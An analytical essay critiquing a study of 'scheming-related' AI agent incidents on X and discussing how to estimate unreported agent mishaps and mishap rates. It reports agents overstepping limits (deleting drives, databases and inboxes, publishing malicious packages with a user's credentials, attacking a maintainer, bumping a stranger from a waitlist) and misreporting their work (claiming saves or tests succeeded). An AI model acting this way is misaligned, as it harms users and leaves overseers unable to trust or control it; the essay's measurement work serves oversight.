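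The study's abstract calls the 183,420 remaining posts "transcripts", as does Satyen Bordoloi, a journalist who criticised the study on the website Sify. Nobody had verified 183,420 conversations, though readers could easily take the word to mean that someone had. A post could pass the screening with an image that was not a transcript, and the paper elsewhere describes these posts as reports that "may or may not be credible". The scoring model scored 99.5 per cent of them below 5.

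Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counted. Another 152 scored 6 and 29 scored 7. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer was the only one to score 8, and none scored 9. A score of 5 means that a mundane explanation is less plausible than a scheming-related one, but that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post has some credibility problem. If the minimum had been 6, the study would have reported 182 incidents.

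Most cases have the lowest passing score, which is plausible because minor or poorly documented cases should outnumber serious ones. But language models also tend to cluster their ratings, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports this weakness in its own automated classification. A slightly stricter or more lenient model could therefore have changed the count by hundreds.

To remove duplicates, software first compared short summaries of the 895 posts and merged those with similar wording. It then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were at least loosely similar. This left 690 groups. A final review of groups with three or more posts raised the total to 698, mainly by separating six unrelated deletions by Claude that the software had merged. The paper calls this review manual, but its list of software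 includes Claude Opus 4.6 for "manual review", so a model apparently did at least part of it.

Merging the 112 posts about Yue's inbox into one incident accounts for more than half of the reduction from 895 to 698. Some of the smaller decisions are doubtful. The review counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although the paper describes two as later reports of events already on the list and another as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. One of the events appears to be the database deletion of July 2025, three months before the study period. In the other direction, the review counted 11 posts about Claude wiping a home directory as one incident, although they span 90 days and it elsewhere treated a span above 60 days as a sign of separate events. These errors probably change the total by only a few per cent.

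### How the researchers checked the scoring

To test the scoring, the researchers chose 52 posts. Some showed the behaviours they were looking for, and others matched the search terms but showed no evidence of them. Two expert reviewers scored every post from 0 to 9. If their scores differed by more than two points, they discussed the post until the scores converged. The consensus score was their average. Nine language models then each scored every post three times.

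The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa counts each disagreement as the square of the difference between two scores. A post scored 4 and 5 adds 1 to the disagreement, while a post scored 1 and 8 adds 49. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two human raters had a kappa of 0.70 with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with their consensus, the highest of the nine models, so the researchers used it for the whole study.

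This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show that the model judges posts better than a person. The average of two reviewers' scores is easier to match than one reviewer's score because some of their errors cancel out. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models and to report its score, so some of its lead may be luck. Kappa also gives little weight to the difference between a 4 and a 5, which decides whether a post counts.

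The main safeguards against fakes and misunderstandings are instructions in the scoring prompt. They tell the model to reject jokes, advertising and role-play and, when in doubt, to choose the lower score and assume a mundane error. A post without a transcript should score 0. The model didn't always follow these instructions. In one listed case, an OpenClaw agent obtained a user's credentials and published malicious packages to a public software registry. The researchers note that the post contained an email exchange rather than a transcript, but they consider it authentic.

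Some of the listed harms also look like ordinary errors. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted a user's D: drive after misinterpreting a request to clear a cache. The researchers concede that limited ability may explain the database deletions and several other severe cases better than scheming does. This leniency about what to include matters less for a count of agent mishaps, because a drive wiped by mistake is still a mishap, but it matters a great deal to anyone who treats the 698 as cases of scheming.

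### The base-rate problem

The validation can't show how many of the 895 posts were false alarms, meaning posts that should have scored below 5. If the scoring model wrongly passed 0.2 per cent of the screened posts, the number would be:

183,420 × 0.002 ≈ 367 false alarms

Those false alarms make up 41 per cent of the 895 posts, even though the model correctly rejects 998 of every 1,000 irrelevant posts. When genuine cases are rare, a filter judges so many irrelevant posts that even a very low error rate makes false alarms a large share of what it passes. Deduplication could increase this share, since false alarms about unrelated events would seldom merge. If none merged, they would make up 53 per cent of the 698 incidents.

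A test with 52 posts is far too small to detect such an error rate. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant, a model that wrongly passes 0.2 per cent of irrelevant posts would have had a 90 per cent chance of making no mistake. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence would have taken about 1,500 irrelevant posts without a single error. An easier check, which the paper does not report, would be to have people score 100 of the 895 posts, drawn at random. If 41 per cent of the 895 were false alarms, about 41 of the 100 should fail.

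The study's own figures suggest that an error rate of 0.2 per cent is close to the worst case. In the first month, 31,159 posts passed the screening and led to 65 incidents, or 0.21 per cent. If the error rate was constant, it can't have been much higher than that, because at 0.2 per cent almost all of the first month's incidents would already be false. At 0.1 per cent, there would be about 183 false alarms in total, a fifth of the 895 posts.

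Screening errors could also have made the count too low. The screening model rejected about 3.2 million posts, and the validation did not measure how many of them were genuine cases. If the model wrongly rejected one post in 10,000, the study missed about 320 cases.

### Why the count rose almost fivefold

The researchers compared the first 32 days of the period with the last 32, and used two other series from X to see whether people were simply posting more about AI:

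| Series | 12 October to 12 November | 9 February to 12 March | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

An appendix to the paper puts the growth in negative posts at 1.39 times, still far below 4.9. Random variation is very unlikely to explain a rise from 2 incidents a day to 10. Across the whole period, the researchers estimate growth of about 47 per cent a month (a coefficient of 0.013 a day). When they adjust for the volume of both comparison series, the estimate falls to about 27 per cent a month (0.008 a day). More posting about AI therefore seems to explain part of the rise, but not all of it.

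The two series show that the rise in incidents was not due only to a general increase in posts or complaints about AI, or to a search that returned more posts of every kind. In either case, incidents would have grown at roughly the same pace as the other posts. The series are much weaker evidence about posts on agents in particular. The 254 additional incidents equal only 0.5 per cent of the posts that passed the screening in the last month, so reports of agent trouble could grow fivefold with hardly any effect on either series.

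False alarms at a constant rate can't explain the rise either. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, about 31 of the first month's incidents and 53 of the last month's would be false. The rest would still have grown almost eightfold, from 34 to 266. False alarms could inflate the trend only if they became more common per post. Perhaps they did because later screenshots showed more agent activity, in which a clumsy error can look like disobedience.

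The models may have behaved worse. Companies released several models with stronger agent abilities during the period, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November and GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But the count can't show whether these models disobeyed more often per task, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that their method can't reliably track such changes.

Growth in agent use fits the timing well. OpenClaw spread in early 2026 and was involved in both the Yue case and the matplotlib case. The paper's examples also suggest a shift toward agents. Judging by the post IDs, only four of the 26 examples date from before late January. All four concern conversations with Gemini or Grok, while nearly all of the 22 later ones concern agents. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so they are weak evidence about the 698 as a whole. Neither comparison series measures agent use. If use grew fivefold,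 the count could have risen this much with no change in how often agents misbehaved.

The share of screened posts that scored 5 rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues take this as a possible sign of more misbehaviour, but they acknowledge that users may have begun to share better evidence. Better screenshots could also have raised the share, because a post needs visible evidence to score 5. The scoring model recorded the type of evidence in each post, so they could test this with data they already have. If the proportion of posts with a readable transcript stayed the same from month to month, better screenshots would be a less likely cause.

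Attention to agents may also have grown much faster than attention to AI in general. Yue's widely read post appeared in the middle of the last month. Deduplication removes repeated accounts of what happened to her inbox, but it doesn't remove stories that other users posted only because they had read hers.

The effects of these causes multiply. After allowing for the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts, reports still rose about 2.9-fold. That rise would be fully explained if agent use had doubled relative to other AI use and users had become 45 per cent more likely to post usable evidence. The study is good evidence that reports of AI systems acting against instructions became much more common on X. More agent use probably contributed a great deal to the increase, and worse behaviour is a possible but unproven cause.

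### Criticism and later counts

Some coverage ignored these alternatives. Common Dreams reported that chatbots were "increasingly going rogue", although many of the cases involved agents and the study counted reports rather than incidents.

Bordoloi objects that the word "scheming" suggests human intent. He argues that an agent may delete files because it misunderstood an instruction, lost track of the context or had unclear permissions. His criticism of the label is fair, and the paper itself describes the line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals as blurred. But he also claims that such failures can explain all 698 cases, though he doesn't examine them individually.

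He also misreads the numbers when he divides 698 by about 180,000, gets 0.39 per cent, and concludes that AI systems show no scheming 99.61 per cent of the time. The larger number is a count of the 183,420 posts that a model selected from X, so the percentage is the share of those posts that led to a counted incident. It can't show how often AI systems misbehave. His proposal to sample the ordinary chats of 100 users would avoid the bias towards striking stories, but such a small sample would probably contain few or no serious mishaps.

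*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, had earlier raised similar concerns about research on scheming in general. It warned against reading human traits into AI systems, relying too much on anecdotes and working without a strong theory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite this critique, and their method addresses its complaint about contrived tests because their cases come mostly from ordinary use. The method still risks attributing human motives to AI systems, because the scoring model has to infer from a screenshot whether an action was strategic.

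The researchers do not claim that every incident is authentic. They compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report their own reactions to medicines, and recommend checking posts against other sources, such as developers' monitoring data. They warn that people on X are more likely than the general public to work in technology, so the collection probably over-represents coding agents.

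The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs the project as the Loss of Control Observatory. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. Software developers posted most of them. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class in Australia so that its user could have a place. It then apologised but couldn't restore the stranger's position.

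The rate reported for July, about 10 incidents a day, was no clear increase on the 10 a day the study had found in February and March. An unsigned summary, 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives 306 incidents for July, 93.67 per cent more than in June, which implies 158 for June, or about 5 a day. If these figures are right and the method stayed the same, the count had halved by June and recovered in July. At the earlier growth rate of 47 per cent a month, July would have had more than 1,500 incidents.

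The Observatory's description of the trend is hard to reconcile with these numbers. According to *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), a Russian news article from September, the centre said incidents had been the most frequent so far in the last two months. If those months were June and July, the claim conflicts with the study. The study's final period had 319 incidents, so either February or March must have had at least 160 of them. The centre may have changed its method, or the summary's figures may be wrong.

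On 29 August, the OECD's monitor added an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), based on a news story about the Observatory's July count. This single entry covers more than 300 reported incidents, some of which may also have their own entries in the monitor.

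## Estimating how many mishaps go unreported

The posts on X and the database records describe only mishaps that someone noticed and made public. In the formula for recorded mishaps, n stands for noticing and d for disclosure. A simpler reporting form could raise d, but it wouldn't capture mishaps that nobody noticed.

### Unnoticed and untold mishaps

Mishaps tend to go unnoticed when the agent's work looks finished and nobody has a reason to check it. An agent compiling sales figures can report a wrong total that looks as plausible as the right one. An agent tidying a folder can change a file that nobody opens for a year. In one case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list, Claude twice told a user that it had saved some files to disk. The files existed only in its context window, and the user lost them when the software compressed that context.

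False reports of this kind are common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that an upload or a test had succeeded. The study could count only the false reports that developers caught, so it can't show how many they believed.

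People are less likely to report a mishap they notice if they can repair it quickly. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined the lines of code that make a program record its own activity, using 4,550 pull requests from 81 open-source projects. People, whom the study calls "silent janitors", made 72.5 per cent of the later repairs to such lines in agents' code. Most of these faults are too small to count as mishaps, but developers probably fix many larger ones without reporting them too. Tang and colleagues also cite a finding from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logged coding sessions, that only 44 per cent of agent-written code survives into the final version. Developers discard code for many reasons, so this isn't a count of faults, but it suggests how much correction can happen without a public report.

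Confidentiality also keeps people quiet. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that developers inside companies may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts, and companies have their own reasons to stay silent. Agents that handle payroll, contracts or medical records are likely to cause both mishaps that nobody notices and mishaps that people notice but don't report publicly. For example, a wrong deduction looks plausible on a payslip, and a payroll manager who spots it will probably correct it and tell only the employee.

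### Estimating a total from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for two lists of mishaps. Suppose list A has 100 cases, list B has 60, and 12 cases are on both. List A then includes 12 of the 60 cases on list B, or 20 per cent. If list B is a fair sample of all mishaps, list A should also include about 20 per cent of all mishaps, which puts the total at 500:

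total ≈ a × b ÷ m = 100 × 60 ÷ 12 = 500

Here a and b are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of mishaps on both. Together the lists contain 148 different mishaps, so about 352 would be on neither.

This formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. Chapman's corrected version avoids both problems:

total ≈ (a + 1) × (b + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 101 × 61 ÷ 13 − 1 ≈ 473

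Even under ideal conditions, an overlap of 12 leaves the estimate very uncertain. Its standard error is about 105, so a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 270 to 680.

The method rests on five assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same kinds of mishap in the same period.
- A mishap's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every mishap has the same chance of inclusion.
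- Someone can tell when two entries describe the same mishap.
- Every entry describes a real mishap.

### How the assumptions fail for agent mishaps

Viral cases make the estimate too low. Suppose 1,000 mishaps happen and 50 of them go viral. Each viral case has an 80 per cent chance of appearing on each list, and each of the other 950 has a 2 per cent chance. Each list will have about 59 cases, and about 32.4 will be on both, nearly all of them viral. The estimate is 59 × 59 ÷ 32.4, or about 107, roughly a ninth of the true number. The large overlap makes the lists look almost complete, although they miss nearly all of the cases that did not go viral.

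Lists that draw on different populations make the estimate too high. Suppose coding agents cause 500 mishaps and office assistants cause another 500. List A comes from programmers' forums and includes 18 per cent of the coding mishaps and 2 per cent of the office ones. List B comes from consumer complaints and includes 2 per cent of the coding mishaps and 18 per cent of the office ones. Each list has 100 cases, but on average only 3.6 are on both, so the estimate is about 2,800 instead of 1,000. Missed matches and false entries also raise the estimate, because both make the overlap too small relative to the lists.

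An analyst can try to correct for viral cases by estimating the viral and quiet groups separately. In the first example, the expected numbers for the quiet group give the right answer (19 × 19 ÷ 0.38 = 950), but in practice the correction would usually fail because there is a 68 per cent chance that the two lists share no quiet case.

More lists can help, because with three or more, analysts can estimate how far the lists depend on one another. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) notes which of several reporting systems recorded each deadly incident, divides the incidents into groups, and estimates how many no system recorded. Analysts still have to assume that the unrecorded incidents follow the same pattern as the recorded ones, which they can't check from the lists.

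Mishaps that nobody noticed cannot appear on any public list, so the estimate covers at most the mishaps that someone could have reported.

### What the existing lists allow

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database "captured only a small fraction" of the 698 incidents they found on X. They don't say how many incidents appeared in both sets or how they looked for matches. Without that number, nobody can calculate a two-list estimate from their comparison.

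Judging by the descriptions, at least four cases are in both collections: Summer Yue's inbox, the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, the deleted D: drive and the wiped servers of DataTalks.Club. The X study merged 112, 6, 7 and 8 posts about them respectively, compared with an average of 1.3 per incident. There may be other matches among less famous cases, which are harder to recognise, but these four fit the pattern in which viral cases reach both lists. The lists also aren't independent, because journalists find stories on X and the database's editors rely heavily on journalists.

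The estimate depends heavily on the missing number of matches. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of the database's records fell within the study's period and met its definition. With 4 matches, the estimate would be 698 × 20 ÷ 4, or 3,490. With 10 matches, it would be 1,396. If half of the 698 incidents were false alarms, both estimates would be double what they should be.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists 16 agent incidents from the AI Incident Database and 20 from AIAAIC, with 6 in common. The simple formula gives a total of 53, and Chapman's version gives 50. Both totals are far too low for agent mishaps in general. Even if only a fifth of the incidents in the X study were genuine agent mishaps, that would be 140 in five months on a single platform. The estimate of 50 is better understood as a rough guess at how many incidents were prominent enough for either repository to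 include.

Other collections are even harder to use. Kumar and colleagues warn that the duplicates in the Agent Incident Registry's sources "cannot reveal how many events were never disclosed or never found". Their search channels overlap, and they didn't sample the channels at random. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers the X study in a single record, so nobody can match the study's nearly 700 cases one by one.

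*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, matching them by type of risk. A match means that the company disclosed that kind of risk, even if its filing never mentions the incident, so the matches do not provide an independent list of incidents.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, use incident databases only to set a lower bound on harm. They build a fuller estimate from other data where they can, and ask experts for a plausible range where they can't. If the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, they recommend giving no estimate. The range for the total number of agent mishaps is probably that wide at present.

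### Underreporting of drug reactions

Medicine has better evidence because researchers can sometimes find the adverse drug reactions that doctors didn't report. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises their review. The studies provided 43 estimates of the share of detected reactions that went unreported. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent.

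According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the review compared voluntary reports with the number of reactions found or expected from monitoring in hospitals and general practices. Such monitoring can detect reactions that the treating doctor never recognised, so the 94 per cent probably includes these as well as reactions that doctors recognised but did not report.

The spread matters more than it may seem. To get from reported reactions to all reactions, one divides by the share that was reported:

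all reactions = reported reactions ÷ (1 − underreporting)

If 82 per cent of cases go unreported, the true number is about 6 times the reported number. At 94 per cent it is about 17 times, and at 98 per cent 50 times. This multiplier varies by a factor of nine even within the middle half of the estimates.

Serious reactions also went unreported, with a median underreporting rate of 85 per cent for specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction. A Canadian study counted 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches, over six years. Only 4 per cent of them had reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had submitted reports for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Severity alone evidently doesn't ensure that a case is reported, and local practice may make a large difference.

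The 94 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for agents. Doctors have training in side effects and an official place to report them, while many people who use agents have no comparable training or reporting channel, which could make underreporting worse. But a deleted database is easier to connect to an agent than a rash is to a pill. Voluntary reports of agent mishaps can also miss most cases, including severe ones, and the share they miss varies too much to borrow a correction from another setting.

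*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports about two eye medicines with a study that actively looked for adverse reactions, expressing both as reactions per 10,000 daily doses. If active monitoring found 40 reactions per 10,000 doses and voluntary reports yielded 2, people would have reported about 5 per cent. Researchers could make the same comparison for mishaps per 10,000 agent sessions. Unlike the two-list estimate, this method doesn't require matching individual cases, but it does require knowing how many sessions there were.

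### Surveys of organisations and developers

A survey is a cheap way to study unreported mishaps because people who didn't report them can answer anonymously. But it needs separate questions about whether people noticed a mishap and whether they reported it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health professionals, and 82 of them (62 per cent) said they had always reported the reactions they suspected. However, 43 of those 82 had never suspected one. Of the 89 who had, only 39 (44 per cent) had always reported them.

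A company that claims to disclose every agent mishap may likewise have noticed none. A useful survey would ask respondents how many mishaps they noticed in the past month, how many of these they told anyone about, and whether they told a colleague, the agent's maker or the public. Researchers could use the answers to estimate d, but not to estimate how many mishaps respondents never noticed.

A question such as "Has an AI agent in your organisation ever done something unintended?" is much less useful, because the share of companies that answer yes would depend heavily on how much they use agents. If 1 session in 1,000 goes wrong, a company that has run 1,000 sessions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one mishap, while a company that has run 10 has a 1 per cent chance. Respondents could also take "unintended" to mean anything from an awkward email to a wiped server.

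Surveys by companies that sell agents or agent security call for particular caution. Agent sellers benefit from a low figure, while security companies benefit from an alarming one and can get it by asking a broad question or inviting customers who already had trouble. To judge a result, readers need the exact wording of the question, the number of respondents, how the company recruited them and the sponsor's name.

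### Auditing random agent sessions

An audit of randomly chosen sessions could measure both unnoticed and untold mishaps. It would have four steps:

1. Auditors draw sessions at random from the logs of a company that provides or uses agents.
2. They review each log together with the files and accounts that the agent changed, and mark possible mishaps.
3. They ask the user whether she wanted the action, whether she had noticed it and whom she had told.
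4. They search public posts and incident databases for the confirmed mishaps.

Suppose auditors review 10,000 sessions and confirm 40 mishaps. Users had noticed 24 of these and made one of the 24 public. The estimate of n is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 45 to 75. The estimate of d is 1 in 24, or about 4 per cent, but its interval runs from 0.1 to 21 per cent. The audit would therefore estimate n fairly well, but it would need to be much larger, or be supplemented by a survey, to estimate d well. Rare mishaps also require large samples. If a serious mishap occurs once in 10,000 sessions, auditors would need to review about 30,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

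The study by Tang and colleagues comes close to such an audit, but its sample isn't random. Its sessions come from developers who published their logs, so private projects and work inside companies are underrepresented. It also counts an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, which leaves out unnoticed mishaps and those the developer fixed without comment.

Its severity results suggest what an audit might find. In 90.5 per cent of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust, and in 8.4 per cent the agent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work the developer hadn't yet saved to it. These figures are approximate, because the language model that rated severity agreed with the human experts in only 64 per cent of the episodes they checked.

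The study also shows why auditors need to consult users. Its first automated pass marked 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected 46 per cent of them. A common error was flagging behaviour as wrong when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. An audit couldn't simply discard such cases, because the developer might have been content or might not have noticed the problem. Logs can also lack context, and in 27 per cent of the confirmed episodes the conversation did not reveal the cause.

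Auditors could check some rules automatically. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) turns written instructions for coding agents into scripts that test whether the agents' changes followed them. Agents complied more often than not, but they almost never followed some instructions. A script can find a violation that no developer noticed, but only if someone wrote the rule down and compliance leaves a visible trace.

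Auditors would also have to decide in advance what counts as one mishap. The AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs of a test and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Most of the 19 came from one sustained activity by a single agent, so auditors could count 19 actions, 10 runs or a few connected events.

Reviewing 10,000 sessions by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. A language model could screen the sessions first. If it flagged 500, people could review those and a random sample of 1,000 from the remaining 9,500, which would take 375 hours. The random sample is essential because it shows what the model misses. If reviewers found 2 mishaps in it, they would estimate that the model had missed about 19 in all.

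The risk to privacy is harder to reduce. A session log can contain passwords, unpublished code and emails from people who never agreed to an audit. Tang and colleagues removed names, contact details and credentials from their records and did not redistribute the raw conversations, but their material was already public. For private sessions, auditors could work on the company's premises and take away only totals. Users would still have to consent, or at least be able to refuse. If those with confidential work refuse most often, the audit will miss many of the sessions whose mishaps are least likely to become public.

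## Why mishap rates for agents are missing

An audit of random sessions would yield a mishap rate because the auditors would know how many sessions they had reviewed. Most other sources on agent mishaps give only a count, and a count can't show whether agents are becoming safer. Incidents in the X study rose 4.9 times in five months. If agent use rose g times over the same period, the recorded mishap rate changed by a factor of 4.9 ÷ g:

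| Growth in use (g) | Change in recorded rate (4.9 ÷ g) | What happened to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | It more than doubled |
| 5 | 0.98 | It hardly changed |
| 10 | 0.49 | It halved |

Nobody has published g for the agents that people complain about on X. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of users of its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. That figure covers one product and only part of the study period, so g could easily have been 5 or more.

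Mengesha and colleagues classify trends by whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling. If g = 2, they would call the trend "escalating", which demands urgent attention. If g = 10, they would call it "mitigating", which suggests that safeguards are working. If g = 5, the rate changes by only 2 per cent, and they would leave the trend unclassified because they treat changes of up to about 5 per cent as flat.

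A reliable value for g would still give only the recorded rate, m × n × d × c, which also falls if users tire of posting about mishaps.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to divide incidents by use, but for advanced AI in general rather than for agents. It combines several data series into an index of incidents and several more into an index of use. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 and the usage index by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. Removing any single series still left a fall of between 69 and 89 per cent.

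The incident index combines records from the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and companies' enforcement figures, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned, although a ban may mean that the company prevented harm. When Trout and colleagues removed the database and the lawsuits, the ratio rose sharply, partly because the remaining series had little data for 2023. They also suspect that underreporting is growing. If the share of incidents that reach the record had fallen by 80 per cent too, the true rate would not have improved. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, but Trout and colleagues cautiously call the result "directional but not definitive".

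### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They recommend specifying the population, exposure, harm and period in a single question before counting anything. For agents, one such question would be, "Of the coding sessions each month in which the agent has write access to a live database, in how many does it delete data against the user's wishes?"

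A mishap rate could use several units as its denominator. Suppose that agents A and B each complete 10,000 tasks in one week, and that A causes 20 mishaps while B causes 10. A's tasks are longer, taking about 40 tool calls each, compared with about 10 for B's.

| Unit | Agent A | Agent B | A's mishaps per 1,000 units | B's mishaps per 1,000 units | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 400,000 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | A |
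| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Sessions | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 2 | B |
| Agent-hours | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 20 | A |
| Users | 500 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | B |

All ten rates are correct. An office manager who wants to know how many of her staff will have trouble this week needs the rate per user. Someone choosing an agent for a particular job needs the rate per task, counting only tasks of that kind, because A's jobs are four times as long as B's and give A more chances to go wrong.

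With some units, the mishap rate can also fall without the agent becoming any safer. An agent that works at half the speed takes twice as long to do the same tasks, which halves its mishaps per hour. A company that starts a new session after ten idle minutes instead of sixty will record more sessions and a lower rate per session, with no change to the agent.

In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, the comparison between editor and command-line agents depends heavily on whether problems are counted per message or per session. They found 0.132 episodes of developer objection per user message when people worked with an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line, so the editor rate was 2.6 times as high. But command-line sessions tend to be longer. The study's percentages imply about 0.85 episodes per editor session and 0.68 per command-line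 session, which makes the editor rate only 25% higher.

Damage that was hard to undo appears to have been more common in command-line sessions than in editor sessions, which reverses the earlier order. The same percentages imply 5 cases in 12,231 editor sessions and 6 in 8,343 command-line sessions, or about 4 and 7 per 10,000. Eleven cases are too few to show which setting is more dangerous, but they are enough to show that the rate per message is a poor guide to serious harm.

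### The case for counting irreversible actions

Most tool calls can't destroy anything. Suppose an agent makes 900 calls a day that only read files and 100 that change them, and causes one mishap a day. An update then makes it read every file twice. Its mishap rate falls from 1 per 1,000 calls to 1 per 1,900, although users lose as much data as before. The rate per call that changes files stays at 1 in 100.

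Irreversible actions, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file with no backup, are a still narrower base for a mishap rate. Counting them comes closest to counting the chances for lasting harm, and the count depends less on how much an agent reads and checks.

This base has its own blind spot. Suppose an agent permanently deletes 1,000 files a month and 10 of those deletions are mistakes. After an update it moves 900 of the files to a trash folder, including 9 of the mistakes. Users now permanently lose one file by mistake instead of ten, but the rate per irreversible action is still 1 in 100. The improvement appears only when a second figure is published beside the first:

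irreversible mishaps per task = irreversible actions per task × mishaps per irreversible action

Neither base works for privacy breaches, because reading a file can itself be the harm, as when OpenAI's agent read internal files on the Medicare server. The denominator for such breaches has to include every access to confidential data.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's autonomy study is the most detailed public account of what agents do in ordinary use. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. Claude read each call with its context, including the conversation so far, and judged how risky the action was and how independently the agent was working. It judged about 8,000 of the actions (0.8 per cent) irreversible. It also found at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions,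 in 80 per cent of the calls, and some human involvement in 73 per cent.

The true share of irreversible actions could be far from 0.8 per cent. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.4 per cent of the reversible actions as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be errors. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its staff couldn't inspect the sampled calls by hand because of privacy rules. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real, and Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. Human involvement is probably lower than 73 per cent, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

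A random sample of tool calls overrepresents agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the sample, but that doesn't mean nearly half of all agents write software. Anthropic also published shares without the total number of calls or any count of mishaps. The study therefore describes opportunities for harm, but readers can't calculate a mishap rate from it.

A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person in seven months. Anthropic also reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so the 400,000 sessions must be a small sample of those that took place.

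OpenAI, which monitors the coding agents its own staff use, has come closest of any developer to giving a figure for flagged sessions. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, and none reached the top level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the alert rate was at most 1 in 20,000.

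The 1,000 alerts are not a count of mishaps. Many came from OpenAI's staff deliberately provoking the agents, so the rate for ordinary work was lower. The monitor may also have missed some misconduct. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which OpenAI cites as evidence against this, but that test covers only cases employees noticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that developers don't disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor. Tens of millions of trajectories could be nearly all of that activity or a minor part.

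The share of sessions flagged depends heavily on the detector. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026), several checks together flagged 55 of 107 sessions (51 per cent), while the check that used only the agent's execution traces flagged 6 (6 per cent). A company could truthfully publish either figure, and a rival with a weaker detector would appear to have the safer agent.

Tang and colleagues come closest to showing whether a rate is changing. From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes of developer objection per user message fell by about 0.1 a year. Better agents may explain much of the fall, but so may the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message. If command-line messages had grown from none to half of all messages, the overall rate would have dropped from 0.132 to about 0.09 even if no agent had improved. Violations of explicit instructions and false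 reports of success also made up a growing share of the episodes, so the problems that remain may be harder to catch.

### Who holds the totals

Model developers know how many requests they receive and can follow whole sessions in their own products, but they see less of what customers' agents do. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions, so it can't count how many tasks those agents attempted. Each customer can count tasks only for its own agents. Probably nobody knows how many tasks OpenClaw has attempted, because it runs on users' own computers with models from several companies.

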